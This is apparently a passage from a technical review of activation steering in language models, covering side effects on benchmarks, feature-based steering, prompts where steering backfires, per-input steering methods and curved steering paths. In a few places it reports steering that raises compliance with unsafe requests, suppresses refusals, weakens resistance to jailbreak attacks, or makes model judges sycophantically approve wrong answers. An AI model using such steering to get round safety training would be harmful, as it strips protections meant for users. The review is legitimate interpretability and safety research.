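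In a similar experiment with sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the harm score on one benchmark fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller shifts may be noise. Even so, a developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have reached the wrong conclusion about the model's safety.

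### Lost knowledge and ability

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy vector raised the MMLU score by 0.01 and subtracting it lowered the score by 0.05. These small changes can be split into an effect of ±0.03 that reverses with the sign of α and a loss of 0.02 in both directions. The reversing effect is consistent with the dot-product formula, and the loss is consistent with damage proportional to α².

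Across the seven behaviours tested, the part of the score change that reversed with the steering direction was between 0.005 and 0.035 in size, and the loss common to both directions was between zero and 0.025. The individual values are imprecise because the test had only 570 questions and the scores are rounded to two decimals. But no vector improved the score on average over the two directions, as we would expect if steering does some damage in either direction.

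Losses were larger on longer answers. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards harmlessness and tested it on MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 conversations on subjects such as mathematics, coding and role play, and GPT-4 scores the model's answers out of 10. They also measured how often a strong attack on the model's safety training succeeded.

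| Strength (size of α) | MT-Bench | Attack success | MT-Bench after KL-then-steer | Attack success after KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% | 6.63 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | 88% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% | 6.43 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% | 5.17 | 74% |

The step from 0.5 to 0.75 brought most of the safety benefit and most of the loss in quality. Stickland and colleagues estimate that losing one point on MT-Bench is, in some cases, roughly equivalent to halving the model's training compute. They added vectors at 21 layers and at every token, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used one layer, so the larger loss may be due as much to the heavier steering as to the harder test.

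The last two columns show the effect of KL-then-steer, the paper's method for reducing side effects. Before deployment, the method adds random steering vectors to the model and trains it to give the same next-token probabilities as the unsteered original. The training uses only ordinary questions, so the model learns to ignore the vectors on those questions, but the vectors still affect its answers to attacks. At a strength of 0.75, the trained model resisted the attack equally well and recovered about a quarter of the lost quality. Retraining the model gives up some of the convenience of steering.

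A program can also avoid steering ordinary requests. Stickland and colleagues used a separate model to classify each request and steered only when it seemed unsafe. This made the model slightly less resistant to attacks but much better at ordinary tasks. Siu and colleagues steered only when the prompt's activation resembled a reference vector. They also removed their usual limit on changes to ordinary answers, to allow stronger steering. When they suppressed refusal, entanglement stayed close to its level under that limit. The approach worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary ones and the program steered when it shouldn't have. When the program does steer, the vector still has its usual side effects.

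A steered model can score lower without having lost knowledge. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) describes adding Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector to models judging whether answers were correct. The vector strongly biased them towards calling answers correct, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell to chance. If half the answers are wrong, a model that approves all of them scores 50%, even if it could still recognise the mistakes without the vector.

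Prompting has side effects too. Stickland and colleagues gave an unsteered model two system prompts that told it to be more cautious. Its MT-Bench score fell to 3.54 with one and 4.44 with the other because it refused too many harmless requests. These drops were larger than the one from their strongest steering vector, but two prompts are a weak test of what prompting can do.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares prompting with several steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using eleven measures of side effects. Side effects generally increased as the target concept became more prominent, and no steering method beat prompting on the overall trade-off. Some weak steering improved off-target scores. This is plausible because an accidental overlap can help as easily as harm, and the damage proportional to α² is still small at low strengths. The comparison rescales each measure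 by its range and then averages all eleven, so its results depend partly on which methods it includes and on giving every side effect equal weight.

### What a feature detects and what it changes

Many sparse autoencoder features have a clear meaning, so steering with them might avoid side effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views. Steering with any of these features at factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU scores, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range.

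Side effects appeared even within the safe range. When the researchers raised a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10%, but its age bias score rose by 13%. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

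An automated process labelled the features based on the texts that activated them. These labels describe what the features detect, but the effect of adding a feature depends on how later layers use it. The link between abortion and immigration may also reflect the training text, where people who oppose one often oppose the other. If so, even a perfectly labelled feature would have this side effect.

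Some side effects were good. Steering with a feature for "multiple perspectives" reduced bias scores in all nine categories of the test and left accuracy about the same. In a small preliminary test, prompts produced off-target effects comparable to those of features. The exact numbers may be unreliable because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. With 29 features and nine kinds of bias, a few large changes could also arise by chance.

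### Choosing a vector by its measured effects

If labels are unreliable, we can choose vectors by measuring their effects. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) developed a method for this, SAE-Targeted Steering, in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They steer Gemma 2 2B with a vector, generate many short texts, and run these texts through the unsteered model. They then use an SAE to measure the average activation of each of 16,384 features. Subtracting the averages for unsteered texts gives the vector's effect on each feature.

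These measurements confirm that the text a feature activates on can differ from the text it causes the model to write. For example, one feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next in such a date.

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula to predict them:

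y = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, y lists its effects on the features, and b contains changes that tend to occur whatever the vector. The column of M for a target feature, M_j, corresponds to u in the dot-product formula, since it points in the direction that raises the feature most for a given length. The new steering vector is

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

scaled to a length of 1. Subtracting the second term is meant to counteract the changes that steering causes in general.

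This formula doesn't explicitly keep the other features constant, but Chalnev and colleagues believe that the data do so indirectly. They had scaled each of the 50,000 vectors to raise the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. A vector that disturbs many features reaches this limit at a low strength, where it has little effect on the target, so the fit favours directions that cause less disturbance.

The method was tested on nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. GPT-4o mini scored 32-token texts for topic and coherence, and the two scores were multiplied. The table gives the average product at the best steering strength for each topic.

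| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |

On the smaller model, SAE-Targeted Steering was the best method for seven of the nine topics. On the larger model, difference-of-means steering beat it on four topics and tied with it on another, so SAE-Targeted Steering's higher average came from large leads on a few topics, especially weddings and praise.

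Chalnev and colleagues also tried solving the linear formula for a vector that raises the target feature and leaves the others unchanged. On the smaller model this scored only 0.120. A vector needs little extra length to cancel one small overlap, as with the refusal direction, but much more to cancel a large one. If the directions for two features have a cosine of 0.95, a vector that moves one without the other must be 3.2 times as long to have the same effect on the target. With thousands of features to keep constant, the solution may have to use directions that barely affect the target, where errors in M matter most.

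The experiment does not show that SAE-Targeted Steering has few side effects. Like AxBench, it scored the topic and quality of the text but did not test whether the model's knowledge, honesty or refusals changed. Both models were also base models, which are not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The coherence scores are also open to doubt, because the correction term alone raised them above the unsteered level. The term also made the model use more proper nouns, which may have raised the judge's scores.

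*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures effects on behaviours instead of SAE features. For Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour before the text degrades. Within that range, they measure how 67 behaviours change as the strength increases. Each result is an estimate of v · u for one pair of behaviours, averaged over many contexts. The choice of contexts matters because a side effect appears only where the affected behaviour can occur. For example, a vector that weakens refusal would look harmless if every test prompt asked for a recipe.

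## Why does the same vector work on one prompt and backfire on another?

Steering can also fail on the behaviour it is meant to change. A sycophancy vector may make a model more sycophantic on most prompts but less sycophantic on the rest, and an average over the test set will hide this. The dot-product formula allows for such failures because the gradient u can differ between prompts. If v · u is negative for a prompt, adding the vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour.

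### Measuring the effect on a single prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied this systematically and were, by their own account, the first to report how the effect varies from example to example. They applied CAA to questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. For each question they computed the logit difference

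m = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

where the scores are the ones the model computes before the softmax. When m is zero, the two answers are equally likely. They measured m at seven steering strengths from α = −1.5 to α = 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. An example with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

These invented results for five prompts show how an average can mislead.

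| Prompt | m at α = −1 | m at α = 0 | m at α = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average rises steadily with α, so the vector seems to work, but it backfires on three of the five prompts. The average still rises because larger gains on the other two prompts outweigh these losses.

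An anti-steerable example can keep the same answer after steering. On prompt 3, steering at α = 1 lowers the probability of the matching answer from 73% to 62%, so it is still the more likely answer. The count of anti-steerable examples also gives a slope of −0.01 the same weight as a slope of −3, so it is best read alongside the sizes of the slopes.

Using m instead of the probability removes the variation that comes from the softmax. In the two-dimensional toy model, the effect of a step on the probability of "great" depended on the starting point, but the same step always adds exactly 2 to m. The softmax therefore doesn't explain why slopes differ between prompts.

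### How often steering backfires

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test other models' personalities, opinions and attitudes to risk. The researchers made each vector from 40% of a dataset and tested it on another 50%.

Slopes varied widely for every behaviour, and in several datasets almost half of the examples were anti-steerable. A vector with no consistent effect would also produce negative slopes about half the time, so in those datasets the vector may have failed to capture the behaviour. But some of the less steerable datasets had two clusters of slopes, one of them below zero. Random variation around zero would not produce this pattern, so something about those prompts must have reversed the effect.

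In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, every prompt should have the same positive slope. These results suggest that the model, which was fitted to averages, does not hold for individual prompts.

A poor choice of layer does not explain the failures. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all behaviours. When they repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer was the same for almost all of them.

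### The answer format can reverse the effect

The researchers randomised whether A or B was the matching answer in each dataset, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers, to keep the vector from encoding a preference for a letter. Even so, many vectors worked better when the matching answer was a particular letter or word. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the matching answer was B, while one for self-awareness as a language model worked better when it was A. Vectors more often worked better with "Yes" than with "No", though this also varied by dataset.

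A vector that simply favoured B would have an average slope of zero, as with the "yes" and "no" answers in the persona tests. A positive average means that the later layers respond to what each letter stands for, but they may do so only partly, which can produce anti-steerable examples. If the behaviour itself adds 0.5 to the slope and a remaining bias towards B adds 1, the slope is 1.5 when B matches the behaviour and −0.5 when A does, so the average is 0.5 even though half of the examples are anti-steerable.

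Language models also tend to favour certain letters without any steering. The standard corrections for this would not help here, because they shift m by the same amount at every steering strength and leave the slope unchanged.

The answer format accounted for much of the variation in slopes in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may lack a linear representation, or that the model may represent what people regard as one behaviour as several.

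These results are also hard to apply to ordinary text because it has no answer letters for the model to prefer. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how reliable steering is, but they can also overstate it. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple-choice scores generally agreed with open-ended ones, but MERA did far better on a one-token refusal test than in open-ended answers. The share of anti-steerable examples in two-option questions is therefore a poor estimate of the share in free text.

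### What happens when the prompt changes

A developer usually makes a vector from one kind of prompt and uses it on many others. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding an instruction to the system prompt or the user's message. For a dataset on whether the model believes that humans are watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans", and another stated the opposite. In some tests, they made the vector from prompts with one instruction and applied it to prompts with the opposite one.

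Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability on the original prompts and on the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. On average, steerability was lower on the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

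To measure the loss, Tan and colleagues divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector made for the new prompts:

relative steerability = slope with the old vector / slope with the new vector

Relative steerability is the old vector's slope on the new prompts divided by the slope of a vector made from those prompts, so slopes of 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.75. Relative steerability tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two kinds of prompt, although the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

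### Better examples do not fix the problem

If vectors fail because their training examples are poor, better examples should help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 of these datasets in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Braun reports the experiments in more detail in his thesis. Both use the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, so they extend the earlier study but do not show that its results hold for other models.

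They varied three elements of the training prompts: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using one, two or all three gives seven prompt types. For each prompt type and dataset, they made a vector from 250 pairs and tested it at α = 1 on 500 new questions in a standard format. They counted an example as anti-steerable if steering lowered m compared with no steering, which is a simpler criterion than a slope over seven strengths.

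Averaged over the datasets, all seven prompt types moved m in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the others. But each also moved m the wrong way on roughly a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even on the six most steerable datasets, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable, some prompt types moved m the wrong way on average.

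More data of the same kind would not have changed the vectors much. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs.

Vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Their effects on individual questions were much less similar. The effects of vectors made from five worked examples alone were even negatively correlated with those of many other types. So how well steering works seems to depend mostly on the behaviour, while which questions it backfires on depends partly on the vector. In principle, choosing the best vector for each question could work better than using any one vector for all of them.

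### Two predictors of success

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that indicate whether a vector will work. One is the agreement between the individual pairs. Let Δᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative activation for pair i, so that v is the average of all N differences. Then

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(Δᵢ, v)

Suppose one behaviour has the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. Another behaviour has the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are as long as the first two. Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, because most of each difference cancels out in the average.

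The other predictor is how well v separates positive from negative activations. Take the dot product of every activation with v, which gives one set of numbers for the positive examples and one for the negative examples. The discriminability index is

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are −1 and 1 and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, about 2% of each set lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% lies on the wrong side.

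Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable examples. Both measures take little compute because they need only the activations already recorded to make the vector.

Part of the link between agreement and average effect may come from the length of v. If all the differences have the same length L, the definition of v implies that

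length of v = L × agreement

In the example, the differences are 3.2 units long, but the vectors are 3 units and 1 unit long. Braun found the same pattern in the real data, where the average difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. At α = 1, behaviours with low agreement therefore got a weaker push, which would reduce the average effect even if v pointed in an ideal direction. The weaker push would not explain the anti-steerable examples as easily, because for small shifts, lengthening v does not change the sign of v · u.

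Raising agreement among the differences between paired training prompts does not necessarily improve steering. Adding an instruction to the prompts made the differences much more consistent than the standard prompts did, but the resulting vectors steered no better. When the prompts with instructions had no filled-in answer, as few as ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set. The differences probably agreed more because all the positive prompts contained one instruction and all the negative prompts contained its opposite, so every difference included whatever the instruction added, whether or not it affected the behaviour. Low agreement is a useful warning sign when comparing behaviours with the same type of prompt, but agreement is not a good target to optimise by changing the prompts.

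Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple for behaviours whose representations are not linear. He argues that the problem is the directions of the differences, because their lengths varied by similar relative amounts in steerable and unsteerable datasets. But the directions could also agree poorly because a dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction, or because the differences contain a lot of unrelated detail from the questions.

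Braun also trained two kinds of classifier to find the directions that best separate the activations. The classifiers separated positive from negative examples with little or no overlap, even for less steerable datasets. This is only weak evidence that a better direction was available, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations he trained on, and with only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups.

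### Does it depend on the model?

Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviours were steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They got similar results with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much more variation between models. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. But they did not test CAA, so their results bear on it only indirectly. Their three methods were:

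- **Function vectors.** The model reads prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. The method averages the outputs of selected attention heads, adds them up, and adds the total to the activation on a prompt without examples.
- **Task vectors.** The method takes the activation at one layer from a prompt with five worked examples and puts it in place of the activation on a prompt without examples.
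- **DoLa.** This method uses no vector. It compares the model's final next-token probabilities with those read from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They measured how much of a model's accuracy with five worked examples the vector could recover when the prompt had no examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that reached each level of recovery.

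| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic, because they use the best settings for each combination. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences. Post-training, such as training to follow instructions, improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse.

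DoLa was tested on only ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised accuracy at picking the single correct answer from 26% to 32% for the original Llama and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. For the other eight models, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

Function vectors are the closest of the three to CAA, since they also add a fixed vector to an activation. Their failures are a reason to test a CAA vector again on every new model. Da Silva and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole task, not on individual prompts, so their results don't show how often CAA backfires. The results are also consistent with the correlation that Tan and colleagues found, because the same behaviours can be easiest to steer in two models even if one model responds much more strongly than the other.

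### Choosing a direction for each input

If the best direction differs between prompts, a program could keep several vectors and choose one for each input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the outputs of attention heads. It builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that shifts the outputs of selected heads in a fixed direction.

For each head, IDEEA sorts the positive activations into two to six clusters and the negative activations into the same number. It then pairs each negative cluster with one positive cluster, and the difference between their centres is a steering vector. It chooses the pairing whose vectors point in the most similar directions, because they are all meant to represent the same concept.

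Suppose the negative clusters have their centres at (0, 0) and (0, 6), and the positive ones at (3, 2) and (3, 4). Pairing them in this order gives the vectors (3, 2) and (3, −2), which have a cosine of 0.38. The other pairing gives (3, 4) and (3, −4), which have a cosine of −0.28, so IDEEA chooses the first. If the clusters are equally large, the ordinary difference of means is (3, 0). It moves an activation at (0, 0) to (3, 0), which is 2 units from the nearest positive centre, while the vector (3, 2) moves it exactly to that centre.

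When the model runs, one version of IDEEA ("nearest-cluster") uses the vector of the cluster whose centre is closest to the current activation. The other ("min-perp") uses the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to preserve as much of the activation's original direction as possible.

The main test scored open-ended answers to TruthfulQA by the share that two other models judged both true and informative. CAA and ITI use one vector for all inputs. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) applies fixed projections instead of a vector, and these are also the same for all inputs.

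| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

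One of the two versions of IDEEA had the best score on four of the six models, and SEA had the best score on the other two. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement over the unsteered models of 34.2% for min-perp and 17.4% for SEA, the strongest of the fixed methods. This gap depends on Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp's gain of 0.293 was a 105% improvement because the starting score was so low. Over the other five models, SEA improved the score by about 21% and min-perp by about 20%. Min-perp beat CAA on every model, which is better evidence that several vectors work better than one, but the comparison is not exact because CAA steers the residual stream and IDEEA steers attention heads.

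In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, both fixed vectors reduced refusals, from 36.5% of answers without steering to 30.6% under ITI and 15.4% under CAA. These figures do not support their further argument that fixed vectors push models into true but useless refusals. The paper describes the rate under ITI as having climbed to 31%, although it was lower than without steering. ITI did increase the share of uninformative answers, from 37.0% to 45.1%. Min-perp lowered refusals to 8.1% and uninformative answers to 15.2%, but SEA, which does not choose a direction for each input, lowered both further, to 7.6% and 10.9%.

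When Wang and colleagues chose the vector for each activation by picking its nearest positive and nearest negative clusters independently, scores fell on all six models, by 0.033 on average compared with the nearest-cluster version. They think fixing the pairs in advance protects the method from noise in the clusters.

In a game about dividing money, the nearest-cluster version improved how closely Llama 3 8B followed four social traits, such as competitiveness, by an average of 292%, slightly more than ITI's 269%. A prompt that named the trait gave a 272% improvement, and one that also described how such a person decides gave 460%. Wang and colleagues treat the longer prompt as an artificial upper limit because it reveals the scoring criteria.

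All these scores are averages. Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions each method made worse, so we can't tell whether IDEEA reduces the number of anti-steerable examples or mainly increases the gains on prompts that were already steerable.

### Choosing a strength for each input

Other methods, such as MERA and In-Distribution Steering, keep the direction but adapt α to the current activation. This can prevent a vector from pushing some prompts too far and others not far enough. But if the slope is negative, every positive α makes the result worse, so the best such a method can do is set α to zero.

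*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) introduces A3S, a method that rewrites a text in the style of a given author and chooses the steering strength α for each text by trial and error. A3S generates a first rewrite using an α found in a calibration step. If that rewrite is usable, A3S raises α in steps until the text breaks down, then goes back. If the first rewrite is already broken, it lowers α until the text recovers. A final search refines α within the usable range.

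A text counts as broken if its ending repeats the passage just before it, or if it reaches the length limit with almost no probability of stopping. Among the usable texts, the method looks for the highest value of

J = α × length of the text / (1 + penalty)

The penalty grows as the steered next-token probabilities move away from the unsteered ones, and it shrinks as the steered probabilities spread over more tokens. The search has to generate each text several times, so it loses some of the speed that makes steering attractive.

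A3S outperformed two other steering methods on most measures of style, but it also builds its vector differently, by combining separate vectors for aspects such as tone and structure. Its better results therefore don't show that adapting the steering strength helps on its own.

J also doesn't measure whether the text has moved closer to the author's style. It rewards a high α as long as the text remains usable, so on an anti-steerable input the search could choose a strong push in the wrong direction. To avoid this, the program would also have to score each candidate's style and include α = 0 among the options.

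## Is activation space curved, and do curved paths steer better?

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long, and the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday is 2.69 long. The midpoint of the line is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. Its distance from the seven days ranges from 0.81 for Tuesday and Wednesday to 1.22 for Saturday, so an activation there would not clearly stand for any day.

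Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in language models in 2024 (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*), so natural activations for some concepts do lie along a curve.

However, a straight path can still work when the days lie on a circle. Suppose the later layers score each day by five times the dot product between the activation and that day's position. An activation at Tuesday's position gives Tuesday a probability of 76%. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday gives Tuesday and Wednesday 29% each, Monday and Thursday 14% each, and the other three days 14% together. As the activation moves along the line from Monday to Thursday, the most likely day still changes from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday in the right order, but with less confidence. Whether a straight path works therefore depends on how the later layers treat points inside the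 circle, which we can only learn by experiment.

### Curves in activations and outputs

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) contains the most detailed experiments of this kind. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token of each question in layer 28, a late layer, so that the model would already have computed the answer.

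They then averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday", which are both Wednesday. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. The curves for weekdays and months form closed loops, while those for letters and ages have two ends.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance

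d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose the model always gives 80% to the right day and 10% to each of its neighbours. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.66 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.95, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. Llama's real outputs for weekdays also form a loop, because the model puts most of its probability on the right day and the rest mainly on nearby days.

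Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance along the output curve between pairs of points by adding up many short steps. They correlated these distances with the distances between the corresponding activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
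| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves have approximately the same geometry, except for scale. Part of the match comes from the method, though. Both curves pass through the ages in the same order, so the distance from 20 to 60 along either curve is the sum of 40 smaller gaps. Two such sums would correlate strongly even if the individual gaps were unrelated. The straight-line figures also come from comparing straight distances between activations with curved distances between outputs. Comparing straight distances in both spaces might have given a better match.

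### Steering along the curve

The researchers also steered along the curve to test whether it affects the model's behaviour, which correlations do not show. For each pair of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, they took 50 points on the curve and 50 on the straight line between the two averages. They replaced the activation at the last token with each point in turn, let the model finish its computation, and averaged the next-token probabilities over 16 questions.

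Along the curve, the probability moved steadily through the answers in between, but along the straight line it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

The dot-product rule above would not produce such jumps, so the later layers must use more than the activation's direction in the plane of the circle. The circle appears in the two largest of the 64 components. If the days also differ in the other 62, a point between Monday and Thursday may lack the values that mark an activation as Tuesday or Wednesday.

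To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each one with the nearest point q on the output curve:

deviation = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For example, suppose steering splits the probability evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the natural output for Monday is 80% Monday, 10% Sunday and 10% Tuesday. The sum is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, and the deviation from this natural output is 0.46. The table gives the total deviation over the 50 points of a path, averaged over many pairs of answers.

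| Task | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The deviation was 2.8 times lower along the curve on average, but on weekdays it was small for both methods. Spread over 50 points, the weekday totals correspond to a typical overlap (the sum inside the logarithm) of 0.99 on the curve and 0.98 on the line. The difference was larger on ages, where the overlap was 0.90 on the curve and 0.76 on the line.

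This measure also does not detect jumps. A path whose output switches directly from a natural Monday to a natural Thursday has no deviation before or after the switch. So the evidence that straight paths visit the answers in the wrong order comes from the plotted probabilities, not from these scores.

### From outputs back to activations

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. Many different activations can lead to the same output, so the search could have ended far from the curve they had fitted to natural activations. The search started from the straight line and could change only the first 32 components.

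The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than the straight line was. R², the measure of closeness, is 1 for a path that lies exactly on the curve. It was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. This is better evidence of a link between the two curves than the correlations are, because the search targeted only the outputs.

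For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to the search, which may have helped. It applied to paths whose distance from the origin strayed from a gradual change between the distances at the two ends. In the circle example, every point on the arc is at a distance of 1 from the centre, while the line dips to 0.22, so such a penalty favours the arc. They did not use it for weekdays, though, and the result there was about as good.

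Two further experiments went beyond single curves. In one, the researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving along this surface changed the predicted position in one direction with little effect on the other, whereas straight paths again made the position jump. This is evidence that a curved path can reduce one kind of off-target effect, but that effect, a change of row when only the column should change, is much simpler than a change in honesty or refusal.

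The other experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path, the decoded frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while the curved path moved it smoothly up the hill. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances between activations. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the probability of each position from the distance between the activation and the average activation for that position, so the two curves had to agree to some extent. The blurred frames are better evidence because the network itself produced them.

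### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest paths under different metrics. A metric G(h) is a matrix that determines how much a small step counts when it starts at activation h. If π(t) is the position on a path at time t and π′(t) is its velocity, then

length = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

- **Flat metric:** G(h) = I, the identity matrix. A step has its ordinary length wherever it starts, so the shortest path is a straight line.
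- **Density-based metric:** G(h) = I / (a × density(h) + b). The density is high where natural activations are common, so steps there count for less. The constants a and b set how much less.
- **Metric pulled back from outputs:** G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI. The matrix J(h) describes how a small step from h changes the output, and g measures the size of that change. The small constant ε gives every step at least some length.

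Under the density-based metric, the shortest path between two days need not follow the circle. The arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line, so the arc is the shorter path if steps inside the circle count for three times their ordinary length, but not if they count for 1.2 times. The choice of a and b therefore helps determine whether the shortest path is curved.

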